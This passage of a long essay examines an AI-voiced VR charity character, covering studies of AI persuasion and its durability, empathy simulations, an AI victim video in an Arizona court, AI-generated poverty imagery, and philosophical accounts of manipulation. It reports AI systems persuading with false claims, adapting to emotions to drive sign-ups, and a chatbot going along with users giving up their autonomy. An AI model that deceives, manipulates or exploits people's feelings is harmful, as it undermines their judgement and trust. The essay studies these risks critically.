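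Two other experiments suggest that AI can change people's moral judgements substantially. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their answer to a trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several, after an AI argued for the other side. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a 9-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings. The average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when the chatbot argued for leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness. Two weeks later, the averages were 7.0 and 4.7.

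The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is how extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. The comparison conversations were about acts with an average rating of 5.4, where there would be little drift, so they are a poor check for it. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. The change between the second and third ratings was not significant, although their abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks.

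### Months later

An earlier study had raised hopes that conversations with AI could have lasting effects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4. Belief fell by about 20% on average and, according to Landes and colleagues, had not changed significantly from that lower level two months later. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues found that such conversations also reduce belief when people think the AI is a human.

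A longer follow-up was less encouraging. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again surveyed the opinions of people who had talked to the AI, the debaters or the canvassers, and gave participants from the donation experiment another £1 to keep or donate.

| Effect compared with the control group | Straight after | At follow-up | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions, after talking to the AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5 to 10 months |
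| Opinions, after talking to a person | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not significant | 5 to 10 months |
| Donations, after talking to the AI | 21.3p | Not detectable | About 4.5 months |
| Donations, after talking to a canvasser | 6.6p | Not detectable | About 4.5 months |

About a seventh of the AI's effect on opinions remained. This was 1.9 points, with an interval of 0.4 to 3.3, so a small lasting effect is likely. It is still more than the human persuaders achieved, and it came from a single conversation of about 15 minutes.

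The donation result is weaker evidence than it looks because the control group started with only 341 people, and even the immediate estimate of the AI's effect had a margin of error of almost 5p either way. The follow-up could easily have missed a lasting effect of a few pence, but it would probably have detected one close to the original 21p.

These results don't contradict the conspiracy study, which stopped at two months. Beliefs about what happened may also be easier to change permanently than opinions about policy, because someone who has learned that a claim is false has less reason to return to it. In any case, the older study measured people's beliefs, not their actions.

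People in the follow-up had to decide again whether to give, whereas a monthly donor decides once and keeps paying until they cancel. Ruth could therefore raise money for years from an effect that lasts an afternoon. That makes the booth more profitable for the charity and makes it more important to ask whether her influence is legitimate.

### Small stakes and paid attention

As in the headset donation experiments, participants gave away small sums that the researchers had provided. The extra 21p can't be scaled up to Ruth's £120 a year, because people who give freely from a £1 bonus may think much harder about a regular payment.

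The participants were also paid for their attention. Simon argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. If the AI raises sign-ups by 20 percentage points among those who talk to it, but only one passer-by in 100 stops, the charity gains two supporters for every 1,000 people who pass. If a headset makes three in 100 stop, the charity gains six, even if the conversation is no more persuasive. The text experiments can't test whether a headset would make more people stop.

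The cost of reaching people also reduces the AI's advantage. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, with this cost included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an AI and $100 with traditional campaigning. That is a useful saving, but far smaller than a comparison of an AI's running costs with a canvasser's wages would suggest.

### False claims that persuade

People changed their opinions more when a persuader, human or AI, made more checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to extract these claims and check them against web searches, and found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants whose partner had made a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims also left people feeling they had learned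 just as much.

This is a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned people to hear true or false claims, and it concerns political opinions rather than donations. Landes and colleagues found that ridiculous reasons backfired. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because few people can spot a wrong figure for rents or shelter places during a conversation, while almost anyone can reject a story about a resentful laptop.

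If Ruth gets such a figure wrong, the visitor will probably believe her and may well donate anyway. The charity needs someone who knows the facts to read what she said, because it can't find these errors by counting sign-ups or asking visitors whether they found her convincing.

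## Whether the simulation gives a true picture

Someone who knows the facts can read what Ruth said and catch a wrong figure for rents. But the booth could mislead visitors even if every figure were right, because much of what they take away is implied by the scene and never stated. A visitor might conclude that most people in shelters are mothers like Ruth, or that nothing could have saved the flat.

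### Six minutes, with a way out

The psychologist Paul Bloom rejected the whole idea of such simulations in *It's Ridiculous to Use Virtual Reality to Empathize With Refugees* (2017). At a New York fundraiser, the International Rescue Committee had let people look around a refugee camp in Lebanon through headsets. Bloom argued that the worst part of a refugee's life is the fear of having to escape your country and start again in a strange one, not the sights and sounds of a camp, and that a headset can't convey that fear.

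Part of the problem is that people in a simulation are safe. During the debates over American interrogation methods in the Iraq war, some journalists asked to be waterboarded to see what it was like. They reported that it was awful, but unlike prisoners, they had chosen it and could make it stop. The charity's visitor is in the same position. Much of the dread a rent letter causes comes from not knowing how things will turn out, and the visitor knows the scene will end in six minutes.

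A short simulation can also make an experience that lasts months or years seem milder or worse than it is. A few minutes of simulated discrimination seem milder than the real thing, because people can shrug off one slight, but years of them can lead to anxiety and depression. A few minutes in a blindfold make blindness seem worse than it is, because they are frightening, whereas people who live with blindness adapt to it.

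Bloom concedes that people probably learn more about a camp by walking through a virtual one than from a film or photographs, and he would be tempted to offer VR to donors himself. His waterboarding example also counts less against simulation than it seems to, because the journalists were right that waterboarding was bad, even though they underestimated how bad. A simulation that is milder than the real experience can still teach something. But visitors can't tell from a simulation whether the real experience gets worse or easier with time, so they need to hear that from someone who has lived it.

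Bloom's own choice of empathy machine is the book, which can follow a person's thoughts over years. The evidence for books isn't strong either, since the best-known result for literary fiction failed to replicate. When Martingano and colleagues compared VR with text about child refugees, VR raised emotional empathy more but had no clear advantage for cognitive empathy, which is understanding what the refugees think and feel.

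### Whom people feel for

Bloom also argues more broadly against using empathy, which he defines as feeling what another person feels, to guide giving. He told Guernica that empathy is narrow because it focuses on one individual. People feel more of it for those who are attractive or similar to themselves, regardless of need, and he would rather donors asked where their money does the most good.

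Part of his argument has weakened, because large replications have since found that people don't give more to a single identified victim. But headset experiences about refugees have had a much larger average effect than those about groups that viewers may blame, which fits his claim that people's feelings depend on who is suffering.

This bias can distort the booth's picture of the shelter before any visitor arrives. Suppose that 60 of a shelter's 100 residents are single men and 15 are mothers with children. A fundraiser who expects a mother to bring in more money will still create Ruth, a mother. Everything she says may be true of somebody, but visitors will leave with the wrong idea of who lives there.

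Jamil Zaki, a Stanford psychologist and one of the researchers behind the *Becoming Homeless* experiments, argues that people have some control over whom they feel for. In a 2014 review, *Empathy: A Motivated Account*, he argued that people seek or avoid empathy depending on what they want. For example, they avoid it when it will be painful or expensive and seek it when they want to be close to someone. On this view, people's empathy is narrow partly because of their motives, and changing those motives can widen it.

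Some VR research supports him. Washington State University's *VR can motivate people to donate to refugee crises regardless of politics* reports that conservatives who watched a documentary about Syrian refugees in a headset felt far more sympathy than those who saw it on a flat screen. This is a fair reply to the charge of narrowness, because it suggests that a headset can extend sympathy to people a viewer might otherwise keep at a distance. But it doesn't answer Bloom's points about safety and time. The extra signatures that Herrera and colleagues collected don't answer them either, since people can sign a petition after getting a quite mistaken impression.

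### The visitor's own mind

The philosopher Erick Ramirez sees a more basic problem than short sessions. In Aeon's *It's dangerous to think virtual reality is an empathy machine* (2018), he borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, who asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat. A person who imagines hanging upside down in the dark learns what that would be like for a person, not what it is like for the bat. Ramirez argues that VR has the same limit between humans, and at best shows what it might be like *for us* to be homeless or to face racism for a while.

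He reasons that how an event feels depends on the memories, expectations and fears of the person experiencing it. A headset replaces what the visitor sees and hears, and perhaps the body they see, but it does not change their memories or expectations. A visitor who has savings and a brother with a spare room still knows this while reading the virtual rent letter, and so would react to it very differently from a tenant who has already been evicted once.

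Green, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Expressions of Self-Determination Theory in the Evaluation of IDEA-Themed VR Storytelling*, had 35 people at an American university watch three films of about four and a half minutes each, on blindness, Alzheimer's disease and a refugee camp in Beirut. In interviews, participants often talked, without being asked, about people close to them who had been through something similar. These memories may have helped them understand the films better, or the films may simply have reminded them of people they knew. The study didn't test what viewers understood, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

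Ramirez and two co-authors took the argument further in *What it's like to be a _____*, arguing that simulations meant to give users another person's perspective are almost always unethical, partly because they deceive users about what they have experienced. They see a particular difficulty where race, gender and class combine, since the same event can mean different things to people with different histories. They advise aiming for sympathy instead. Erraticus' *Virtual Reality Is Not An Empathy Machine* (2018) describes sympathy much as psychologists describe empathic concern, and notes that it doesn't require imagining that you are someone else. By that standard, the shelter scene is easier to defend than the flat, because in it the visitor stays who they are and Ruth does the explaining.

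Francisco Lara and Jon Rueda accept the limit but draw a milder conclusion in their 2021 paper, *Virtual Reality Not for "Being Someone" but for "Being in Someone Else's Shoes"*. A headset can't turn the visitor into Ruth, but it can put them in something like her situation, and that may be worth doing.

The disagreement is about what the visitor is supposed to learn. Ramirez is right that visitors mostly find out how they themselves feel, which is a problem if the aim is to teach them how Ruth felt. But their own reaction is useful evidence if the aim is to show how quickly a rent rise can cost someone a home. For example, a visitor who used to blame homeless people may notice that they couldn't think of a way out either.

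A simulation can teach a false lesson. Participants in *Becoming Homeless* couldn't change the outcome, so anyone who concluded that no tenant could have kept the flat was relying on a limit of the software. Real tenants sometimes win an appeal or find a cheaper place, and only data on evictions can show how often.

### Does taking a perspective make people more accurate?

Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley tested this directly in 25 experiments published in 2018. They told some participants to take another person's perspective, then compared everyone's guesses with the correct answers. Participants tried to identify emotions from faces and postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, spot lies, and predict their spouse's tastes and opinions.

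Eyal and colleagues found no consistent sign that perspective-taking made people more accurate, though most people asked beforehand expected it to help. If anything, it made people slightly less accurate overall, and it occasionally made them more confident. It led people to rely less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

In the last experiment, some participants could talk to the other person about the subject before guessing. They became more accurate, but participants who only took the other person's perspective did not. Eyal and colleagues concluded that people need new information and can't get it by thinking harder about what they already know. This conclusion fits Kalla and Broockman's doorstep experiments, where hearing someone's story seemed to matter most.

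None of these experiments used a headset, and a simulation does provide new information. But if the designers have guessed wrongly about what eviction is like, visitors will learn the mistake too, and may feel surer of it because they went through the simulation. Visitors can also ask Ruth questions, but a language model's answers are not equivalent to those of someone who has been homeless.

### What a blindfold teaches

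Disability simulations are a much older form of the same idea, in which people spend time in a wheelchair or a blindfold to find out what disabled people's lives are like. In 2015 Arielle Silverman, a psychologist who is blind, published *Stumbling in Their Shoes* with Jason Gwinn and Leaf Van Boven. The paper reports two experiments in which participants did everyday tasks blindfolded and then judged what blind people can do.

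People who had worn a blindfold to simulate blindness rated blind people as less capable of working and living independently than other participants did. The comparison groups included people who had simulated a different impairment and, in the second experiment, people who had only watched someone else wear the blindfold. Those who had worn it also expected to cope worse and take longer to adapt if they went blind themselves.

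These exercises can produce strong feelings that mislead people. Bloom describes another study in which students took off their blindfolds and said things like "thank God I'm not blind". They gave higher estimates than a control group of how much fear, anger and confusion blind people feel every day. According to Bloom, blind people are about as happy as sighted people. He cites Silverman's point that a simulation shows at best what it is like to *become* blind, on the first day, before learning any of the skills that come later.

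If a simulation leaves an employer feeling sorry for blind people but thinking they can't do the job, that employer is worse for a blind applicant than one who never took part in the simulation. Researchers who measured the effect with a questionnaire about concern might still count it as a success.

Designers can try to avoid this by showing skill as well as loss. *Notes on Blindness*, one of the films Green and colleagues used, draws on the experiences of John Hull, who lost his sight in 1983, and takes the viewer through parks and streets as he came to know them. Viewers probably learn something truer from it than from a blindfold, but Green and colleagues didn't measure whether viewers' beliefs about blind people became more accurate.

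Both of the charity's scenes have the blindfold problem. In the flat, the visitor goes through the worst afternoon of a tenant's year with none of the tenant's experience of landlords and housing offices. In the shelter, Ruth talks about her first night. Visitors could easily leave with more sympathy for homeless people but also thinking them less able to hold a job or look after a flat, a belief that a housing charity especially doesn't want its neighbours to hold.

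### The Pelkey video

The most closely examined case of an AI speaking for a real person is from an Arizona courtroom. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey at a traffic light in 2021. In OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025), Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, told NPR that she had trouble writing a statement for the sentencing but kept hearing what her brother would say. She wrote that down, and an AI-generated video presented her words with a likeness of his face and voice. Her family played the video to the judge in May 2025.

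The judge knew he was watching AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the later ruling at length, the figure on the screen first explained that it was a version of Pelkey recreated from his picture and voice profile. The script followed this with a claim that the video was "a true representation" of who he had been, words of forgiveness, and a line in which the figure told Horcasitas that in another life the two men could have been friends.

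The two sides disagree about whether the video made clear who wrote the words. The state and the family argued that it plainly credited Wales, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). Horcasitas's lawyer told the appeals court that the video didn't disclose the author, the Associated Press reported in The Akron Legal News. She also said her client had no real chance to rebut it. Prosecutors knew the family would speak but not what form the statement would take.

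Judge Todd Lang said from the bench that he "loved that AI" and felt that it was genuine. He gave Horcasitas ten and a half years for manslaughter, the longest sentence available and more than the prosecutors had asked for. Such a severe sentence is odd after a message of forgiveness, and nobody can say how much the video affected it.

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. According to Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, the court did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the video, but found the synthetic part unreliable because it presented what his sister imagined as coming directly from him. The judges wrote that "no disclaimer could cure that error", as Bot Mutiny reports.

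Nobody could ask Pelkey for his consent. The state argued that his sister had been close to him and that the video matched something he had written, which his brother read out in court. That is some evidence that he would have agreed with the sentiment, but his sister still wrote the words.

Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she meant to sway the judge, and asked whether anyone leaves a film complaining that it was too powerful. She told the Associated Press that her only goal was to humanise her brother. The two aims are compatible, and most people who write such statements probably have both. She respects the ruling and is prepared to read the same script aloud to the same judge at the new hearing. This time the judge will see a grieving sister saying what she believes her brother would have felt, and can allow for that.

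The ruling creates no rule for charity booths, because a criminal court has to be fair to a defendant who could go to prison, and a charity appeal has no defendant. But its reasoning applies to Ruth. Visitors who see a sign that reads "Ruth is an AI" learn how the charity made the character, but not whose opinions they are hearing. Some of her lines come from interviews, staff may have written others, and the model generates the rest during the conversation.

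In December 2024 another American judge, Andrew Siegel of Florida, put on a headset to see a confrontation from the viewpoint of a defendant who had waved a loaded gun at wedding guests and said it was self-defence. He later rejected the claim, according to Newsday. Everyone in the courtroom knew that the headset showed the defendant's version. One case can't establish that this knowledge was why he rejected the claim, but it shows that someone can see an event from another person's viewpoint and remain unconvinced.

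### A refugee made from documents

Wales knew the person she was writing for, whereas the makers of Ask Amina, the simulated refugee from the Metche camp, had no particular person in mind. Albrecht used "anthropologist agents", AI systems that gather and organise cultural and background material on their own. The project also produced Ask Abdalla, a fictional commander in the Rapid Support Forces, the Sudanese armed group that many of the camp's refugees had fled.

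No refugee wrote Amina's lines, and since she is modelled on a population, no single person could agree to the portrayal or refuse it. People who answer an aid agency's survey agree to be counted, but it's a stretch to say they have also agreed to let an avatar speak as one of them.

Her makers openly call her simulated, but she talks as a mother would. She told a reporter from 404 Media that she had fled Al Junaynah in June 2023 and was trying to keep her kids safe. The reporter objected that the UN itself considers dehumanisation a major problem for refugees, yet was now representing them with something that isn't human.

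UNU-CPR, the UN University centre behind the project, replies that it wants to start a discussion about what responsible use would require, and isn't proposing such characters as a ready solution. That is a reasonable purpose for an experiment, but it would be a poor defence for anyone who used Amina to make a case to donors, as Albrecht suggested aid workers might.

### Poverty without a photographer

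Some aid campaigns have used pictures of people who don't exist. Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher in Antwerp, has collected more than 100 AI-generated images of extreme poverty from social media campaigns by charities and individuals. The Guardian's *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies* describes images of children huddled in muddy water and an African girl in a wedding dress with a tear on her cheek. *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*, a comment by Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025), calls this "poverty porn 2.0" in its subtitle.

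The person who writes the prompt decides what the people in these images look like, and nobody pictured can object. Alenichev thinks this is part of the appeal. In PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025), he says synthetic images are cheap "and you don't need to bother with consent". The head of Freepik, a stock-photo site where such images are common, blames customer demand and compares policing it to drying up the ocean.

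Futurism's *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money* reports that Plan International used AI-generated images in a campaign against child marriage, and that the United Nations made AI "re-enactments" of sexual violence. Plan said it wanted to protect the privacy and dignity of real girls, and it has since advised its staff against using AI to depict individual children. The UN took its video down.

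Plan's reason deserves more respect than the cost argument. A girl forced into marriage at 13 may be in danger if her face appears on a poster, and she probably could not freely agree to it. But a drawing would protect her just as well, and a realistic image adds only the false impression that a photographer recorded a real event.

A picture of an invented girl in an African village still depicts African villages, and the people who live there have to put up with what viewers conclude. Health Action International accepts that a charity might defend AI images when funding is being cut, but objects that the campaigns used them to repeat old stereotypes. An image generator tends to return what appeared most often with "poverty" in its training pictures, so a charity that wants something else has to know what is wrong with the first result.

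Some critics of these images still accept some uses of the technology. The Independent's *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped* asks charities to refuse AI stock images, but praises a project where photographers, campaigners and AI specialists supervised the work closely. An essay published by NGV, an Australian art gallery, opposes empathy machines of any kind and asks who controls them and who profits. Paying the people whose stories went into Ruth, and giving them a say over the script, would partly address the concerns about control and profit.

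### Comparing the character with a survey

An assessor can begin by asking the character and the people it represents the same questions. Albrecht did this with Amina, comparing her answers to survey questions with those of actual refugees. The questions have to be new to the model. If the survey is among the character's sources, a close match shows only that the model can reproduce its source material.

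A character that matches the majority on every question can still be misleading, because few residents may share its full set of answers. Suppose an assessor asks ten yes-or-no questions, and 60% of residents say yes to each. A character that says yes to all ten agrees with the majority every time, but if the answers are unrelated to one another, only about six residents in 1,000 would answer the same way (0.6 to the power of 10). So the assessor should also ask how many residents have a story like Ruth's from beginning to end.

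The more important comparison is between the residents and what visitors believe about them afterwards. The charity could ask residents a set of factual questions, such as whether they had a job when they lost their home, and ask visitors to guess the percentage who said yes. Each visitor's error is

error = (1/k) × Σ |eᵢ − sᵢ|

where k is the number of questions, eᵢ is the visitor's guess for question i and sᵢ is the survey figure. If 40% of residents had been working and a visitor guesses 15%, the error on that question is 25 points. The charity should work out the error for each visitor before averaging, because otherwise high and low guesses cancel out. Comparing headset visitors with people who read a leaflet would then show which group had the truer picture. Visitors should also rate how sure they are, since an experience that makes people more confident without making them more accurate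 has done harm.

At least a few of the questions should be about what residents can do, to detect the effect that Silverman and colleagues found. The survey should also be checked for whom it leaves out, because a shelter can question its own residents but not people who are sleeping on a friend's sofa.

### Asking the people it depicts

People who have been homeless can tell when a line sounds wrong, which survey figures won't show, and the charity already knows some of these people. Hata and colleagues had two of the Chinese students behind GroupEnvoy check its replies, and set a design rule that the agent's statements should be traceable to something members of the group had said. In Ruth's case, reviewers could see each reply next to the interview passage it came from, so they would notice any reply without one.

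If reviewers check n randomly chosen replies and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n. After 30 error-free replies, it could still be one in 10, and it takes about 300 to lower that limit to one in 100. Reviewers should concentrate on the questions visitors actually ask, including hostile ones, and especially on any that the interviews don't cover.

The choice of reviewers also matters. Two former residents who are grateful to the charity may be slow to criticise it, and a mother who lost her flat to a rent rise can't judge how the story sounds to a man who left prison with nowhere to go. Hata and colleagues also want such an agent to seem both typical of its group and recognisably individual, but those aims conflict. Using several named characters, each based on one consenting person, would reduce the conflict and make it much easier to tell whose words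 a visitor has heard.

### A list of what was left out

Some gaps will remain, and the charity can state them where visitors will read them, before the donation request. For this booth the list might be:

- You could take the headset off. Tenants can't.
- You saw one afternoon and one evening. Ask how long people usually stay in the shelter.
- Nothing you did in the flat could change the ending. Some real tenants do keep their homes.
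- Ruth combines several people. Most residents of this shelter are single men.
- The model wrote some of her answers itself, and no resident has checked them.
- You didn't see the residents who go to work in the morning.

Such a list also helps the charity, because it could fix some of the items. The script could let the tenant win one time in five, if that is how often it happens, and Ruth could talk about her job. The court in Arizona thought that a disclaimer couldn't fix a statement attributed to the wrong person, so if the list has to include a sentence like "Ruth's opinions on the council are ours", the charity should take those opinions out of the script.

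## Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Suppose the charity fixes everything on that list. Former residents have checked Ruth's lines, the figures are right, and visitors leave with a fair idea of who lives in the shelter. Ruth could still get visitors to donate in a way they would resent if they understood it.

Few people would object to the following version of the booth, so it is a useful starting point for seeing what would make the booth manipulative. A sign at the entrance says that Ruth is an AI character based on interviews and that the charity will ask for a donation. Visitors hear her story and question her. She asks once for ten pounds a month, visitors take off the headset, and anyone interested takes a form home.

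In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) define persuasion as influence that a person could at least in theory resist. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good research on exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. Simon says more simply that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them.

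El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. If Ruth tricks a visitor into giving, she wrongs the visitor even if the money does good and the visitor never misses it. Honest persuasion can turn out badly too, for example when accurate information persuades someone on a low income to promise money they can't spare.

### Five accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, surveys the main answers. Each works well for some versions of the booth and badly for others.

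One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, as a subliminal advert would if such adverts worked. Taken strictly, this means that almost nothing a fundraiser might do is manipulation. If Ruth falsely says that the shelter will close on Friday, and the visitor thinks about the claim and decides to give, the lie has worked through the visitor's reasoning. Giving visitors virtual hands in the flat is more likely to count. Banakou and colleagues believe that a virtual body changes people's racial associations without their awareness, and if the flat did the same for attitudes to homeless people, visitors would have no argument to examine. Taken loosely, the idea covers any influence that isn't rational. That is far too broad, because it would include graphic warnings about smoking and a parent asking a child how she would feel if someone took her toys.

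Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, observed that people who would never assault or rob anyone often manipulate their friends and families. He argued that states of mind have standards. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. He defined manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of those standards. On this account, the false deadline is manipulation, and so is a scene designed to make visitors feel far guiltier than they have reason to.

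Philosophers disagree about whose standards count. Noggle's original version uses the influencer's own, so a fundraiser who sincerely believes a wrong figure manipulates nobody by quoting it. Other philosophers use objective standards. Noggle's version is hard to apply to Ruth, because it is unclear whether a language model has any view of how much guilt is appropriate, and the charity may never have thought about it.

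Noggle's account also has trouble with pressure. Suppose Ruth asks for the money and then waits, looking at the visitor, for 20 seconds. Someone might sign just to end the silence, without any false belief or misplaced emotion. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to cover this, arguing that such pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. That is plausible for some visitors, but others may sensibly decide to sign now and cancel in the morning, in which case they are not acting against their better judgement.

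In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as covert influence on people's decisions that finds and exploits weaknesses in how they decide. Their companion paper, *Online Manipulation* (2019), opens with a report that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt worthless or insecure. The teenagers could see the advert but not why it had appeared just then. This account explains what would be wrong with taking down the booth's sign or secretly tracking visitors' pupils, but it doesn't cover manipulation in plain view. If Ruth asks a visitor how they can go home to a warm flat and leave her daughter here for the sake of ten pounds, she is guilt-tripping them even though they know exactly what she is doing.

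If manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion, the guilt trip and the long silence clearly count. In 1986 Faden, Beauchamp and King described a doctor who makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. A disappointed look from Ruth could have the same effect. But taking down the sign puts no pressure on anyone, so most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure treat such pressure as only one form of manipulation.

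For Michael Klenk, manipulation is a kind of carelessness, in which the manipulator uses whatever works without caring whether it shows the other person good reasons. This is the easiest account to apply to an AI system, because it doesn't require anyone to intend anything sinister. A charity that tells the model to maximise sign-ups and never reads the conversations is careless in this sense, even if Ruth happens to behave well. But whether a charity counts as manipulative can then depend on something that makes no difference to the visitor. One charity might use a script because former residents thought it explained their lives best, and another might use the same script because it got the most sign-ups of 50 versions. Visitors to both booths would hear the same words and have the same reasons to give. It is debatable whether the second charity has manipulated its visitors or has merely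 been lucky.

Some philosophers doubt that any definition can cover all these cases. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, none of them essential. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the worrying feature and asking whether it is a problem. Her approach is more useful to the charity, which has to decide about a silence or a sensor without an agreed definition.

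### Can compassion be evidence?

Noggle's test for emotions is whether they suit the situation. Ruth appeals mostly to feeling, so whether the appeal is manipulative depends largely on whether a visitor's compassion can be a good guide to what to do.

The argument that it can starts from the fact that people often know something without giving it any weight. A visitor may have read that 100 people sleep in the shelter and given it no further thought. If Ruth's story makes the visitor care, the feeling has corrected a failure to take the number seriously. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulation.

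The argument against is that a skilled production can create the feeling whether or not there is a reason for it. A feeling F is evidence of a real need N only to the extent that it is more likely when the need is real:

strength of evidence = P(F | N) / P(F | not N)

Suppose a plain account moves 40% of listeners when a shelter badly needs money and 10% when it doesn't. Listeners are then four times as likely to be moved when the need is real, so someone who thought the chance of real need was 50% should raise it to 80% after being moved. Now suppose a team adjusts the voice, music and timing until the story moves 90% of listeners when the need is real and 85% when it isn't. The story moves far more people, but the ratio falls from 4 to about 1.06. Being moved is now almost no evidence of real need, and the same listener should go from 50% to only 51%.

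Defenders can reply that visitors already know homelessness is real and need the feeling only to give it due weight. That is a good reply, but it requires the feeling to be proportionate, and nobody can measure how much compassion a homeless mother deserves. Still, some cases are clear. A heart still pounding from the landlord's phone call is no reason to give more to the shelter. If a visitor learns that the shelter has enough money until spring and still feels an urgent need to donate tonight, the shelter's situation no longer justifies that urgency.

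Compassion can also help visitors see that Ruth's situation matters, but not whether this charity would spend ten pounds well or whether a food bank would spend it better. If the scene leaves them too upset to consider those questions, it has harmed their judgement, even though their compassion was appropriate.

### "Every charity does this"

Fundraisers can fairly object that if appealing to feeling is manipulation, then every charity poster showing a sad dog is manipulative. Philosophers have had the same argument about commercial advertising. Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp argued that advertising can be manipulative when it does more than inform. Robert Arrington thought it very rarely is, and Michael Phillips collected evidence that critics greatly overestimate its power.

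The objection shows that the use of feeling can't be what separates the acceptable booth from the unacceptable one. But it doesn't show that all emotional influence is acceptable just because some is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded underground train who can't help bumping into people, but isn't therefore entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door. Also, unlike the booth, a poster can't ask passers-by what worries them and then talk about it.

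Theatre is a more difficult comparison, because audiences buy tickets to be moved and generally don't mind what techniques a play uses to make them cry. The charity's visitors also agreed to a moving experience, so there is little wrong with their tears in the flat. But they may not have agreed to have the same techniques used on them while they decide whether to donate.

A bolder defence is that the results, such as the beds it pays for, justify the manipulation. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The standard counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On one common view, manipulation always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. Even then, the interrogator should use an honest method if one would work.

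The charity has honest methods available. Plain facts did well both in the Save the Children experiment and with readers of the homelessness fact sheet. The charity also cannot say that it is acting for the visitor's own good, as someone who tricks a friend into seeing a doctor might. And since every charity believes in its cause, an excuse that worked for this one would work for all of them.

### What changes when an AI does the asking

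A street fundraiser can flatter people and watch for a softening expression. El-Sayed and colleagues think generative AI adds new risks because it can adjust its approach with every reply and, over a long conversation, influence someone in steps too small to notice. Nobody reviews most of these conversations. The researchers cite a study in which a dialogue system that adapted to users' apparent mood had shorter and more persuasive conversations.

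In a headset, the system could also adapt to reactions the visitor hasn't chosen to reveal, using heart-rate and pupil data like those Wei and colleagues gave their chatbot. A visitor who keeps a straight face while Ruth talks is keeping a reaction private, and a pupil sensor takes away that choice. Ruth's gaze and expression can also make her seem more human. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that building rapport this way always risks deception, because the system has no feelings behind the expression.

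Adapting to the listener isn't wrong in itself. If a visitor mentions being a landlord, Ruth can explain what a landlord could have done for her, which is more useful than a general appeal. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation as such, though they warn that it makes manipulative tactics more effective. The purpose of the adaptation matters. Software that looks for signs of confusion and explains again helps the visitor think. If it instead uses those signals to find the remark most likely to produce a sign-up, the charity won't know whether it is helping the visitor think or not.

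Manipulation can also arise this way without anyone intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content and keeps whatever increases a target behaviour. It could easily settle on tactics that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say that software can manipulate only in a loose sense, because it has no intentions. Others trace the manipulation to a designer who took too little care to prevent it. The second view is more practical for the charity because it identifies someone who can change the target.

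A fundraiser who tries a guilt trip affects one person, but a line in Ruth's prompt affects every visitor to every booth, so each mistake matters more. Repetition is a separate problem. If Ruth were also an app that sent a message every Sunday, some people would eventually give in. Michael Cholbi has suggested that people worn down by persistent temptation can form intentions that don't reflect what they value.

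People may also hand over the decision without being pushed. The Decoder reports that researchers at Anthropic found users of its chatbot Claude voluntarily giving up their autonomy, and Claude going along with it. If a visitor asked Ruth, "Should I do it?", she would be answering on behalf of the charity that wants the money.

### Arguing back less

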